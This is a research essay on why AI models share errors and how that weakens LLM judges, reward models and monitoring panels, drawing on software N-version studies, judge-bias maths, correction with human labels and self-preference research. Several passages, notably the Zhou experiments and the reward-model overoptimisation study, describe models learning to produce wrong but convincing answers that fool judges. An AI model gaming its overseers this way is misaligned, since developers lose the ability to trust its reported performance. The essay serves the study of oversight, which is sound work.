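Two models trained on entirely separate text would still share some errors, because some questions are hard for almost any system. In the 1980s, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the consequences of this for software. Engineers hoped to make critical systems reliable by having several teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote, which works best if the versions fail independently.

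Let θ(x) be the probability that an independently written program fails on input x. The average failure rate is then

p = average of θ(x)

On any single input, two programs fail independently, so they both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ)

Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty, meaning how much the failure probability varies between inputs. It cannot be negative, so two independently built programs fail together with probability greater than p² unless every input is equally hard.

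The formula accounts for the earlier example of 200 very hard questions among 1,000, where each model had an 80% chance of missing a hard question and a 5% chance of missing an easy one. The average failure rate is 20%, so a simple calculation predicts that both models will fail on 4% of questions. The actual figure is

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13

That is more than three times the simple prediction, although neither model has influenced the other. If every question were either trivial or impossible for both models, the correlation between their errors (phi) would be 1. So even a perfect correlation can't by itself show that shared training data is responsible.

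In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment. Working from the same specification and without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed 200 test cases and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few mistakes caused most of the joint failures, and the most prominent involved geometry.

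Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

Many of these programs contained the same geometric mistake. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The agents often calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But a much smaller circle can contain the points when they form a long, flat triangle.

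Using a different agent system helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 and the worst count from 10,469 to 419, but it could not remove an error that two of the three programs shared.

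The programmers in the 1986 experiment had no shared web training data, yet they also made errors in the geometry. Their shared failures suggest that much of the overlap in errors comes from the task itself. However, they worked from the same specification and had taken similar university courses, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of task difficulty.

### When two systems find different things hard

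Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that the same inputs are hard for both systems. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a more general version for a model that writes code and another that checks it:

P(flaw escapes) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A is the chance that the first model, the writer, introduces a flaw, and θ_B is the chance that the second model, the checker, misses it. The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two models tend to find the same inputs hard, but it can also be negative. Suppose the writer makes errors on 20% of geometry problems and no others, the checker misses 20% of errors in logic problems and no others, and the test is half geometry and half logic. Each model has an average failure rate of 10%. If their failures were unrelated, 1% of answers would contain a flaw that the checker missed, but here the checker catches every flaw.

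Under the formula, shared data causes two models to share errors only if learning from the same text makes their difficulties more alike than they would otherwise be. The fact that two models fail together is not enough to show this.

Ghanem proposes testing this by comparing how often a checker misses a model's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted independently. If it misses 40% of the model's own flaws and 25% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.6, and the checker is worse at catching that model's errors than at catching errors in general. The planted flaws would need to be about as hard to catch as the model's own, or the ratio would partly reflect the difference in difficulty.

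### Architecture, common teachers and post-training

Models from different companies share more than web text. Many use the same architecture, the *transformer*, which weighs the relevance of earlier words as it processes each new one. Some may also have been *distilled* from the same stronger model, meaning that they were trained on its outputs. Developers also use similar data and methods to turn pretrained models into assistants.

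Goel and colleagues did a small comparison of models with different architectures. They took two Falcon models of similar size from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, one a transformer and the other built on an alternative architecture called Mamba, and compared both with transformers of similar accuracy from Meta and Mistral.

| CAPA between | Pretrained models | Instruction-tuned models |
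|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon transformer and other developers' transformers | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Falcon Mamba and other developers' transformers | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |

Among the pretrained models, the two Falcon models resembled each other most, despite their different architectures. Sharing a developer mattered more than sharing an architecture. Training data is an obvious candidate for the cause, but the developer also chose the training recipe.

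Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, changed the order and made the transformers from different developers four to seven times as similar. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rose more steeply with capability among tuned models, and suggest that developers may have used similar tuning data. But part of the increase in similarity could come from the measure, CAPA, which rises with confidence, since tuned models may be more confident.

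*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied human-like reasoning biases in language models and concluded that pretraining creates them and fine-tuning shifts them. Chance also affected how strong the biases were. When the researchers fine-tuned a model three times on the same data with different random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the random choices in training), some biases nearly vanished in one run and were strong in another. Averaging the runs brought back the original model's pattern of biases.

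Sharing a developer has a modest effect in Chen's figures too. Among 15 models, the average error correlation on a mixture of tests was 0.53 for pairs from the same developer and 0.46 for pairs from different developers. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Most of the correlation therefore remains when the models come from different developers, as one would expect if it came mainly from the difficulty of the questions or from something the whole industry shares.

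None of these studies isolates the effect of distillation from a common teacher. The near-identical pair from Google and Writer suggests some undisclosed connection, since models trained only on similar web pages would be unlikely to agree on 99.87% of their joint errors. That connection could be a common teacher, a common base model or something else.

### Experiments that change the training data

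The concern that shared components cause shared failures is known as *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using the example of employers choosing between applicants. Each employer may do best by using the most accurate algorithm available, but if they all use it, they all repeat its mistakes. Even without any unusual event, they can end up worse off together than if they had used less accurate, independent judgments.

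Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market with real résumés. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. Around 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the simulation shows correlated decisions but not necessarily correlated errors.

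In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues proposed the *component-sharing hypothesis*, that systems sharing components will more often all fail the same person. To test the effect of sharing data, they trained simple classifiers on credit and census records. One classifier might predict whether a person had a job, and another whether the same person had health insurance. They compared classifiers all trained on the same people with classifiers each trained on different people from the same population.

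Classifiers trained on the same data had nearly the same accuracy as those trained on separate data, but sharing data increased the number of people whom every classifier failed. This is direct evidence that shared data can cause shared errors. In some tests, however, separate data led to equal or greater overlap in errors. The effect also weakened as the datasets grew, because two large samples of the same population contain much the same information.

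That last result matters for language models, which learn from trillions of words. Two companies' models could train on entirely different web pages and still make similar errors if both sets of pages were typical of the web. Removing duplicate documents would then do little to make the errors less similar. To get an overseer that makes different errors, a developer might need a different kind of source, such as laboratory records instead of web articles about chemistry.

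*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of image classifiers whose training differed by increasing amounts, from a different random starting point to a different dataset. The share of images that only one model in a pair classified correctly grew as the training differed more. Training on a different dataset had the largest effect.

The closest experiments on overseers involve reward models. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. Within each size, the copies differed only in random seed, which set both their initial parameters and the sample of web text they saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, with different seeds, to produce five reward models.

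The 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. They disagreed more when picking the best of many responses, because the response a model scores highest is often one it has overrated. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses. Models from other runs gave those winning responses significantly lower scores, and two models from different runs picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. The difference between same-run and different-run models remained in larger models.

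An overseer therefore benefits from coming from a separate pretraining run, even one on the same text. But some errors persisted across all seeds. When Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models from separate runs and trained assistants to score highly on the combination, the assistants still learned to use formulaic answer formats, and models trained to summarize still wrote summaries that were too long. All five reward models had the same weakness, which could have come from either the human preferences or the web text they were all trained on.

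*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) offers a theory of why retraining with a new seed fixes some errors and leaves others. It distinguishes errors that depend on chance during training from errors that depend on the training sample. Several training runs are unlikely to all get a question wrong if most runs on that dataset would get it right, but every run may fail if the dataset lacks the necessary information.

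If a group makes up one in 1,000 people, a training sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. Every model trained on that sample may then misjudge the group. If three models each had their own sample, the chance that all three samples missed the group would be 0.37³, or about 5%. A single shared sample would have to be three times as large to make the risk that low. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case this problem is unavoidable, and that the models can be highly accurate overall while all failing the same people.

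Their proof concerns missing information in simple yes-or-no classification. A false claim repeated across the web is a different case, because more data from the same source would contain more copies of it.

If missing knowledge caused many errors, a model that missed one question should tend to miss others that depend on the same knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such groups of questions in the answers of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options, the remaining pattern was barely detectable. This is evidence against large blocks of knowledge that some models have and others lack. The method can reveal little about a gap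 common to all 24 models, because it depends on differences between them.

The evidence therefore only partly establishes that shared data causes shared errors. Training small classifiers on the same sample can cause them to fail on the same inputs, and building reward models from the same pretraining run makes their errors more alike. Overlapping web data is a plausible cause of shared errors among large language models from different companies, but no experiment described here separates its effect from the effects of task difficulty, shared teacher models and similar post-training.

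A decisive experiment would train models on different collections of text, with several random seeds for each collection and everything else held fixed, and compare their errors on the same questions. *PolyPythias* (2025), a public set of fifty pretraining runs, supplies half of this design by showing how much language models differ when only the seed and data order change. The other half would be matching runs on different text. If models trained on different text shared fewer errors than models that differed only in seed, the text would be responsible for the difference.

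The cause of the shared errors would affect how developers choose overseers. If it is mostly shared text, an equally capable model trained on other sources could catch many of the errors. If it is mostly the difficulty of the questions, that model would fail on the same ones, and developers would need a more capable overseer or a check that does not rely on a model's knowledge, such as running the code.

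## When a judge misses the errors it would make itself

A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that the overseen model makes and its judge systematically fails to notice. The cause is missing or false knowledge. The judge would have given the same wrong answer, or it lacks the fact that would expose the error. Favouritism is a separate problem, because a judge that overrates its own outputs may know the right answer. Hiding an answer's author might make such a judge fairer, but it wouldn't help a judge that has also wrongly learned that pale laurel is safe for dogs.

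In the worked example with 1,000 four-option questions, models A and B are each 80% accurate and choose the same wrong option on 72 questions. Suppose B now judges A without an answer key. It answers each question itself and passes A's answer if the two match. The table compares B with another judge that is also 80% accurate but whose errors are unrelated to A's.

| | Judge B | Judge with unrelated errors |
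|---|---|---|
| A's 800 correct answers: passed | 720 | 640 |
| A's 200 wrong answers: passed | 72 | 13 |
| Accuracy reported for A | 79.2% | 65.3% |
| Wrong answers among those passed | 9.1% | 2.0% |

A's true accuracy is 80%, so the score B gives it is almost exactly right and the other judge's score is far too low. But B misses 36% of A's errors, while the other judge misses only 7%.

### How a good average hides missed errors

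B's score is accurate because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. It rejects 80 correct answers and passes 72 wrong ones, so its total is off by only 8. Dorner and colleagues, whose work on judging the newest models appears below, define a judge's bias as the difference between these two kinds of mistake:

bias = (share of answers wrong × share of those passed) − (share of answers right × share of those rejected)

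For B, this is 0.2 × 0.36 − 0.8 × 0.10 = −0.008, or just under one percentage point. For the judge with unrelated errors, it is 0.2 × 0.067 − 0.8 × 0.20 = −0.147. A judge whose errors overlap with the model's passes more wrong answers and rejects fewer right ones. Both changes raise the score, and here they happen to raise it to about the right level.

Developers often test a judge by how often its verdicts match an answer key. B also scores higher on that test, with correct verdicts on 84.8% of A's answers, compared with 82.7% for the other judge. Most of A's answers are correct, so accepting correct answers raises a judge's score more than catching errors does.

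Someone who wants only a benchmark's average score might reasonably prefer B. For a monitor, individual verdicts matter more than the average, and they also matter in training because a model rewarded for 72 wrong answers may learn to repeat them. Tests of judges should therefore report the share of wrong answers caught, which is 64% for B and 93% for the other judge.

### Weaker models gain and stronger models lose

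The cancellation depends on A and B being equally accurate. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company on the HELM leaderboard and used it as a judge, marking the other models against its answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated models more accurate than itself. Some judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own company.

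The next table extends the worked example to a weaker and a stronger model. We assume that each model, like A, chooses the same wrong option as B on 60% of the questions that it and B both get wrong.

| Overseen model | True accuracy | Errors shared with B | B's score | Errors B misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 160 of 400 | 65.6% | 24% |
| A | 80% | 120 of 200 | 79.2% | 36% |
| Stronger | 95% | 40 of 50 | 81.4% | 48% |

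The weaker model gets credit for 96 wrong answers that match B's and loses credit for only 40 correct ones. The stronger model loses credit for 160 correct answers because B got those questions wrong. B's scores shrink the true gap between the weakest and strongest models from 35 points to 16. B also misses a larger share of the strongest model's errors than of any other model's, even though it scores that model too low.

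*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, on yes-or-no questions, a judge can even rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One model gets those 80 and 10 others right, and a second model gets those 80 and 15 others right. Marked against the judge's answers, the first model scores 90% and the second scores 85%, because each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against the model.

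Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, to grade the ten models that did best on that test. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee accurate scores. If a judge's verdicts match the truth on 85% of answers, its score for a model could still be 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, the judge could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true accuracies differed by nearly 30 points. Typical errors will be smaller, but leading models often differ by only a point or two.

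### Correcting the score with human labels

A developer can remove the bias by having people mark a sample of the answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's two pass rates, for correct and for wrong answers, into the estimate of a model's score. B passes 90% of A's correct answers and 36% of its wrong ones, so

0.792 = 0.90 × accuracy + 0.36 × (1 − accuracy)

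Solving gives an accuracy of 80%, which is correct. But the same two rates would give 84% for the stronger model instead of 95%, because B's pass rates for that model are different. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each judge-model pair separately.

Dorner and colleagues study a related method called *prediction-powered inference*. The judge scores a large number of answers, and people mark a small sample of them. The developer then adds the average difference between the human and judge scores in the sample to the judge's overall average. The result is unbiased however poor the judge is, but a poor judge saves few human labels. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weighting of the two sources,

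share of human labels saved = r²

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For B, r is 0.53, so it saves 28% of the labels. For the judge with unrelated errors, r is 0.62, and the saving is 38%. The judge whose raw score was 15 points too low is the more useful one after correction.

Neither judge saves half of the human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge only as accurate as the model it marks can save at most half, and a less accurate judge must save less. In their experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses, larger savings were rare and occurred only when the best models judged much weaker ones. Anyone evaluating a new model that is more accurate than every available judge will therefore still need more than half of the human labels.

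Calibration also doesn't change the individual verdicts. After the developer corrects the score B gives A, B still passes 72 wrong answers, and nobody knows which ones.

### Choosing a judge that makes different errors

A natural response is to pick a judge whose errors overlap less with the model's. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested whether this overlap predicts over-generous judging. They measured shared errors among 18 models on biology and psychology questions. Three judges, including GPT-5, then marked answers to law and business questions.

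For each judge and model, Kuai and colleagues calculated what share of the answers the judge passed were correct. They then measured how far this fell below the judge's usual share. The shortfall tended to be larger when the model and judge shared more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.51 for failing on the same questions and 0.52 for choosing the same wrong option. The same measures also predicted shortfalls on a set of mathematics problems, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.46.

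Their measures account for question difficulty and tempting wrong options by giving extra weight to cases where two models both miss a question that most others answer correctly, or choose the same wrong option when few others do. Ordinary error correlation had almost no relationship with the shortfall (0.06).

However, part of the relationship may come from differences in accuracy. Both successful measures tend to rise as a model makes more errors, and so does the share of judge-approved answers that are wrong. In the earlier example, 15% of the answers B passes from the weaker model are wrong, compared with 3% from the stronger one, even though B misses a larger fraction of the stronger model's errors. Comparing equally accurate models would be a cleaner test.

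Other evidence is more encouraging about judges from different families. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the first model's answer and calculated how improbable each token was under the second model, without asking it for a verdict. A high score means the second model would have been unlikely to write that answer, which may be a sign of an error.

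Success was measured by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, detection by a second model averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 using the first model's uncertainty about its own answer. The best highlighted result was 0.90, for Qwen2.5-7B detecting errors by OLMo-7B, a model of about the same size from a different family. Across the MMLU pairs, detection was not clearly related to how much more accurate the second model was.

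Gorbett and Jana conclude that a verifier with a different architecture can be enough on this kind of test, even if it is no more capable than the model it checks. This is consistent with the evidence of shared errors, because a verifier can be useful while still missing a group of errors it shares with that model. Judge B, which passes 90% of A's right answers and 36% of its wrong ones, would score 0.77 on their measure, compared with 0.87 for the judge with unrelated errors.

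The paired models also differ in more than architecture. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B are the same size, but Qwen2.5-7B answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly and OLMo-7B answered 56%. On trivia questions without supporting text, a larger Llama model detected a small Llama model's errors better (0.94) than Qwen2.5-7B did (0.74). The larger Llama model was also better at answering the questions, so the judge's knowledge seems to have mattered more than whether it came from a different family.

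All of these models had eight billion parameters or fewer. There is evidence that more capable models share more errors, so the result may not hold for the best current systems.

### Judging without a reference answer

Many judges rate a response by how good it looks, without answering the question themselves or seeing a reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models this way and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses seem strong when read alone. The ratings also changed from one run to the next.

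On technical subjects, how convincing an answer looks is a poor guide to whether it is correct. One question in *No Free Labels*, a collection of model answers marked for correctness, asks for a comparison of three methods of reporting one company's ownership of another. A judge that does not know the accounting rules can still recognize a clear, well-organized answer, but a wrong answer may also be clear and well organized.

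Training on the judge's preferences makes this weakness worse. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and then trained on its own preferences. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

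The model had learned to produce wrong answers that judges accepted, including judges it had never trained against. After training, a Llama judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers and a Gemma judge accepted 92%. Requiring approval from judges of three model families still let through 55%. Independent judges with the same acceptance rates would have unanimously accepted about 47%, so correlated verdicts explain only a small part of the failure. The main problem was that each judge accepted most of the wrong answers.

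The experiment exaggerates the effect for ordinary use, because Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left more wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the model could reason first, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy was roughly 9 to 13 points. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the judge's scores became inflated in three of five training runs and stayed level in the other two.

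#### Answering before judging

The judge in Zhou's main experiment could solve 93% of the problems itself, so it had the knowledge to reject most of the wrong answers but did not use it. Telling it to recompute the solution hardly helped, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a 128-question test. The figure fell to 1.2% when Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, although the judge could see the answer it was judging throughout. Seeing that answer had apparently biased the judge's attempt to check it.

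The remedy also prevented false progress when the model trained on the judge's verdicts. The judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across the audits. However, the model's accuracy did not improve much.

Answering a question before judging does not give a judge knowledge it lacks. Judge B in the worked example answers every question first and still passes 36% of A's errors. Zhou's analysis shows that such a judge can pass a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. B gets 60% of the questions that A misses wrong, so it can pass at most 60% of A's errors. This limit offers little protection when two models get many of the same questions wrong.

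A programming test supports the point. Zhou generated 16 programs for each problem and selected one that the judge approved, if any. When a judge with eight billion parameters solved the problem itself before judging, the gap between approval and actual success fell from 38 to 23 points. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

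#### Giving the judge a reference

A reference answer can supply knowledge that the judge lacks. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models could judge an answer accurately even after answering the question wrongly themselves. In the worked example, a correct reference would let B reject all 200 of A's wrong answers, if B compared the answers correctly.

Finding someone to write the reference is difficult. If another model writes it, the reference may contain the error that the judge needs to catch. People can write references only for tasks they can do, so the method cannot directly solve oversight of a superhuman system. A single reference can also mislead a judge on open-ended tasks, because a good answer may take a different approach.

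*GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, has three models from different developers grade each essay against a reference solution and uses the median grade. The researchers also submit three control answers for every case: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. A judge that gives high marks to the wrong case's solution is probably rewarding legal style over substance. The controls are less likely to reveal a shared legal misconception, because none is a plausible answer to the right case with one mistaken step.

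### How many judges a panel is worth

Developers often combine several judges and take a majority vote, hoping that one judge's mistakes will be outvoted. If n judges make independent errors, averaging their votes divides the variance of the error by n. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times larger than that. The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges that would give an average with the same variance:

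effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label of 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation ρ would help little, because the effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Five of the nine judges already gave an effective number of 1.96.

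The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, barely more than its best member, which scored 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges' errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may be differences of convention, since the models called sentences contradictory more readily than the human labellers did. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

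*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues in which models agreed more often than chance when asked about random strings. No knowledge of a subject could guide their answers, so the agreement must have come from shared tendencies.

Treating correlated votes as independent can also produce false confidence in a comparison. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges compared two sets of responses on 100 prompts, giving 1,000 votes. A test that counted every vote separately gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold, while a test that counted each prompt once gave 1.52, below the threshold. The two tests disagreed in this way in up to 28% of the study's simulated comparisons.

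The effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. A panel with a low effective number can still be right nearly all the time if each judge is accurate. The same study found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation may fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

### Whether mixing model families helps

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found little benefit from mixing model families. Error correlations averaged about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the study kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

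*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that differences in capability mattered more than differences in company. On one set of preference questions, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open model was only 0.07. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8.

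More independent evidence did not always produce better verdicts. On 400 pairs of responses from that set, the majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was correct 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Each difference is ten pairs or fewer, so neither shows a reliable advantage.

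Amazon researchers got a more favourable result when checking labels for online products. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) combined seven model families with three prompts each to make 21 judges. The judges decided whether a product description supported a claim about an attribute such as colour. The panel reached 95.0% accuracy, and no single judge did better. Three judges from different families reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for three judges from one family with different prompts.

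| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges*, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| *Agreement*, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| *Agreement*, leading and open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
| *SynthAVE*, seven families | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.0% |

The accuracies come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the panels. The effective numbers of judges are more consistent, and even a panel of 21 was worth fewer than three independent judges. Scarinci and colleagues do not claim that their judges are independent.

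Their answer key also favoured the panel. Experts reviewed only the 11% of cases in which the panel disagreed with the label that the data generator had assigned. In all other cases, the key used the panel's verdict as the correct answer, so any judge that had voted differently was marked wrong. The researchers checked 400 of these cases and overturned 12, none of which were among the 100 unanimous ones. The key was therefore mostly sound, but scores based on it are weak evidence that the panel beat every individual judge.

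The studies disagree less than they appear to. Using judges from several model families seems better than asking one family the same question in several ways, but the judges are still far from independent. Mixing families may help most when the answer is in the text the judges are given, because they then depend less on what they learned in training.

A panel may also do worse than its best member even when errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, their majority is right only 87% of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the middle verdict of three LLM judges never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points, which this effect could partly explain. But the LLM judges also repeated the errors of a different type of automated judge. On 92 health-answer verdicts that the other judge got wrong,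 the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance.

Weighting the votes can recover some of the loss when one judge is much better than the others. In a test by Kuai and colleagues, a simple majority of three judges was right on 84.7% of answers. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised this to 88.1%, and also penalizing shared errors added only 0.1 percentage points. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where the judges were closer in accuracy, the best stable weighting method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

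### Checks that do not depend on a judge's knowledge

Running a program can expose an error that every judge misses, without anyone having to understand how the program works. In Zhou's programming test, three judges from two model families unanimously approved 16% of the programs that failed their unit tests, about 2.4 times the rate expected if their verdicts were independent.

Tests catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. *Pramana* (2026) points out that unit tests miss bugs, so they provide only partial ground truth, even for measuring how good a judge is. In Ron and colleagues' missile experiment, 200 test cases did not catch the agents' shared geometric mistake. If a model writes both the program and its tests, it may leave the same case out of both.

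Bauer excludes compilation, formal proof and account reconciliation from a theory of shared verification failure because these checks follow fixed rules rather than a model's judgment. They are still narrow in scope. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but someone must decide whether it is the theorem the user needed.

Most advice, essays and conversation can't be checked this way. To find the errors a judge misses in them, a developer needs some answers from a source that doesn't depend on the same training text, such as a vet's records of the dogs they treated.

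## When a judge favours its own outputs and those of similar models

A judge may often choose its own answers for reasons other than *self-preference*, the tendency to rate its own outputs above what their quality warrants. It may write better answers than the other models. It may have learned a false claim that appears in its answer, and would approve that claim from any author. Or it may favour a style that it also writes in, such as numbered lists.

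These explanations are easiest to tell apart on questions with a known right answer. The table shows what it means when a judge chooses its own answer over a rival's.

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer right | Acceptable, but may reflect a taste in style | Correct |
| Own answer wrong | A harmful mistake | No worse than choosing the rival's |

Only the bottom-left cell rules out the possibility that the judge preferred its own answer because it was better. Even there, the judge may have acted on a mistaken belief, such as the one about pale laurel. To distinguish this from self-preference, researchers need to know how the judge treats the same false claim when another model wrote it.

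### Whether judges recognize their own writing

An early explanation was that models favour their own text because they recognize it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person. It had to pick the better summary in one test and the one it had written in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

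For every pair of models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 1, so on at least some articles both models preferred their own summaries. At most one model can have been right in each of those cases.

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognizing its own outputs makes a model prefer them. They used 500 articles to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, which both models then did more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. The effect also appeared on a second set of articles not used in training.

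Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned models, so better writing probably doesn't justify the fine-tuned models' stronger preference for their own. The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Those models' scores fell on the same line.

That last result suggests that nothing specific to the self-recognition training produced the relationship. But it also means that training unrelated to authorship moved both scores together, so a third factor, such as confidence, may have been responsible. The scores average the probability that a model gives to its own summary, and fine-tuning on self-recognition made the models more confident in their choices. Greater confidence would raise both scores for a model that already leaned slightly towards its own summaries in both tests.

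Panickssery and colleagues accept that their experiments support the causal explanation but do not prove it. They also had no independent ratings of which summary was better.

### Whether familiar text is enough

A judge could favour its own writing without recognizing it as its own. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a low score means the model might well have written something similar. A model's own outputs usually have low perplexity for that model. If judges reward text that is easy for them to predict, they will therefore favour their own outputs.

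Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on conversations in which people had chosen between two models' responses. They first measured self-preference by comparing the judges' choices with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models.

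Some of that gap may come from the difficulty of the comparisons rather than from self-preference. People chose GPT-4's response in 88% of these comparisons, so the ones it lost were probably close. Any imperfect judge would be wrong more often on close comparisons, even without favouring any model's outputs.

The perplexity test partly avoids this difficulty. Most of the six open models tested gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. When perplexity was equal, most of the judges chose their own text about as often as other models' text. Authorship therefore seemed to have little effect once Wataoka and colleagues had accounted for familiarity.

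Perplexities were unavailable for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias. Later tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models found the same sensitivity to perplexity, but included no human ratings of those models' own responses.

If familiarity is the cause, self-preference is largely a general preference for a style of writing that the judge happens to share. The judge should then also favour the outputs of other models that write in a similar way, and hiding the author's name would not help.

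### Whether the preferred answers are better

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate deserved preference for a judge's own answers from bias. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, exam questions and programming tasks.

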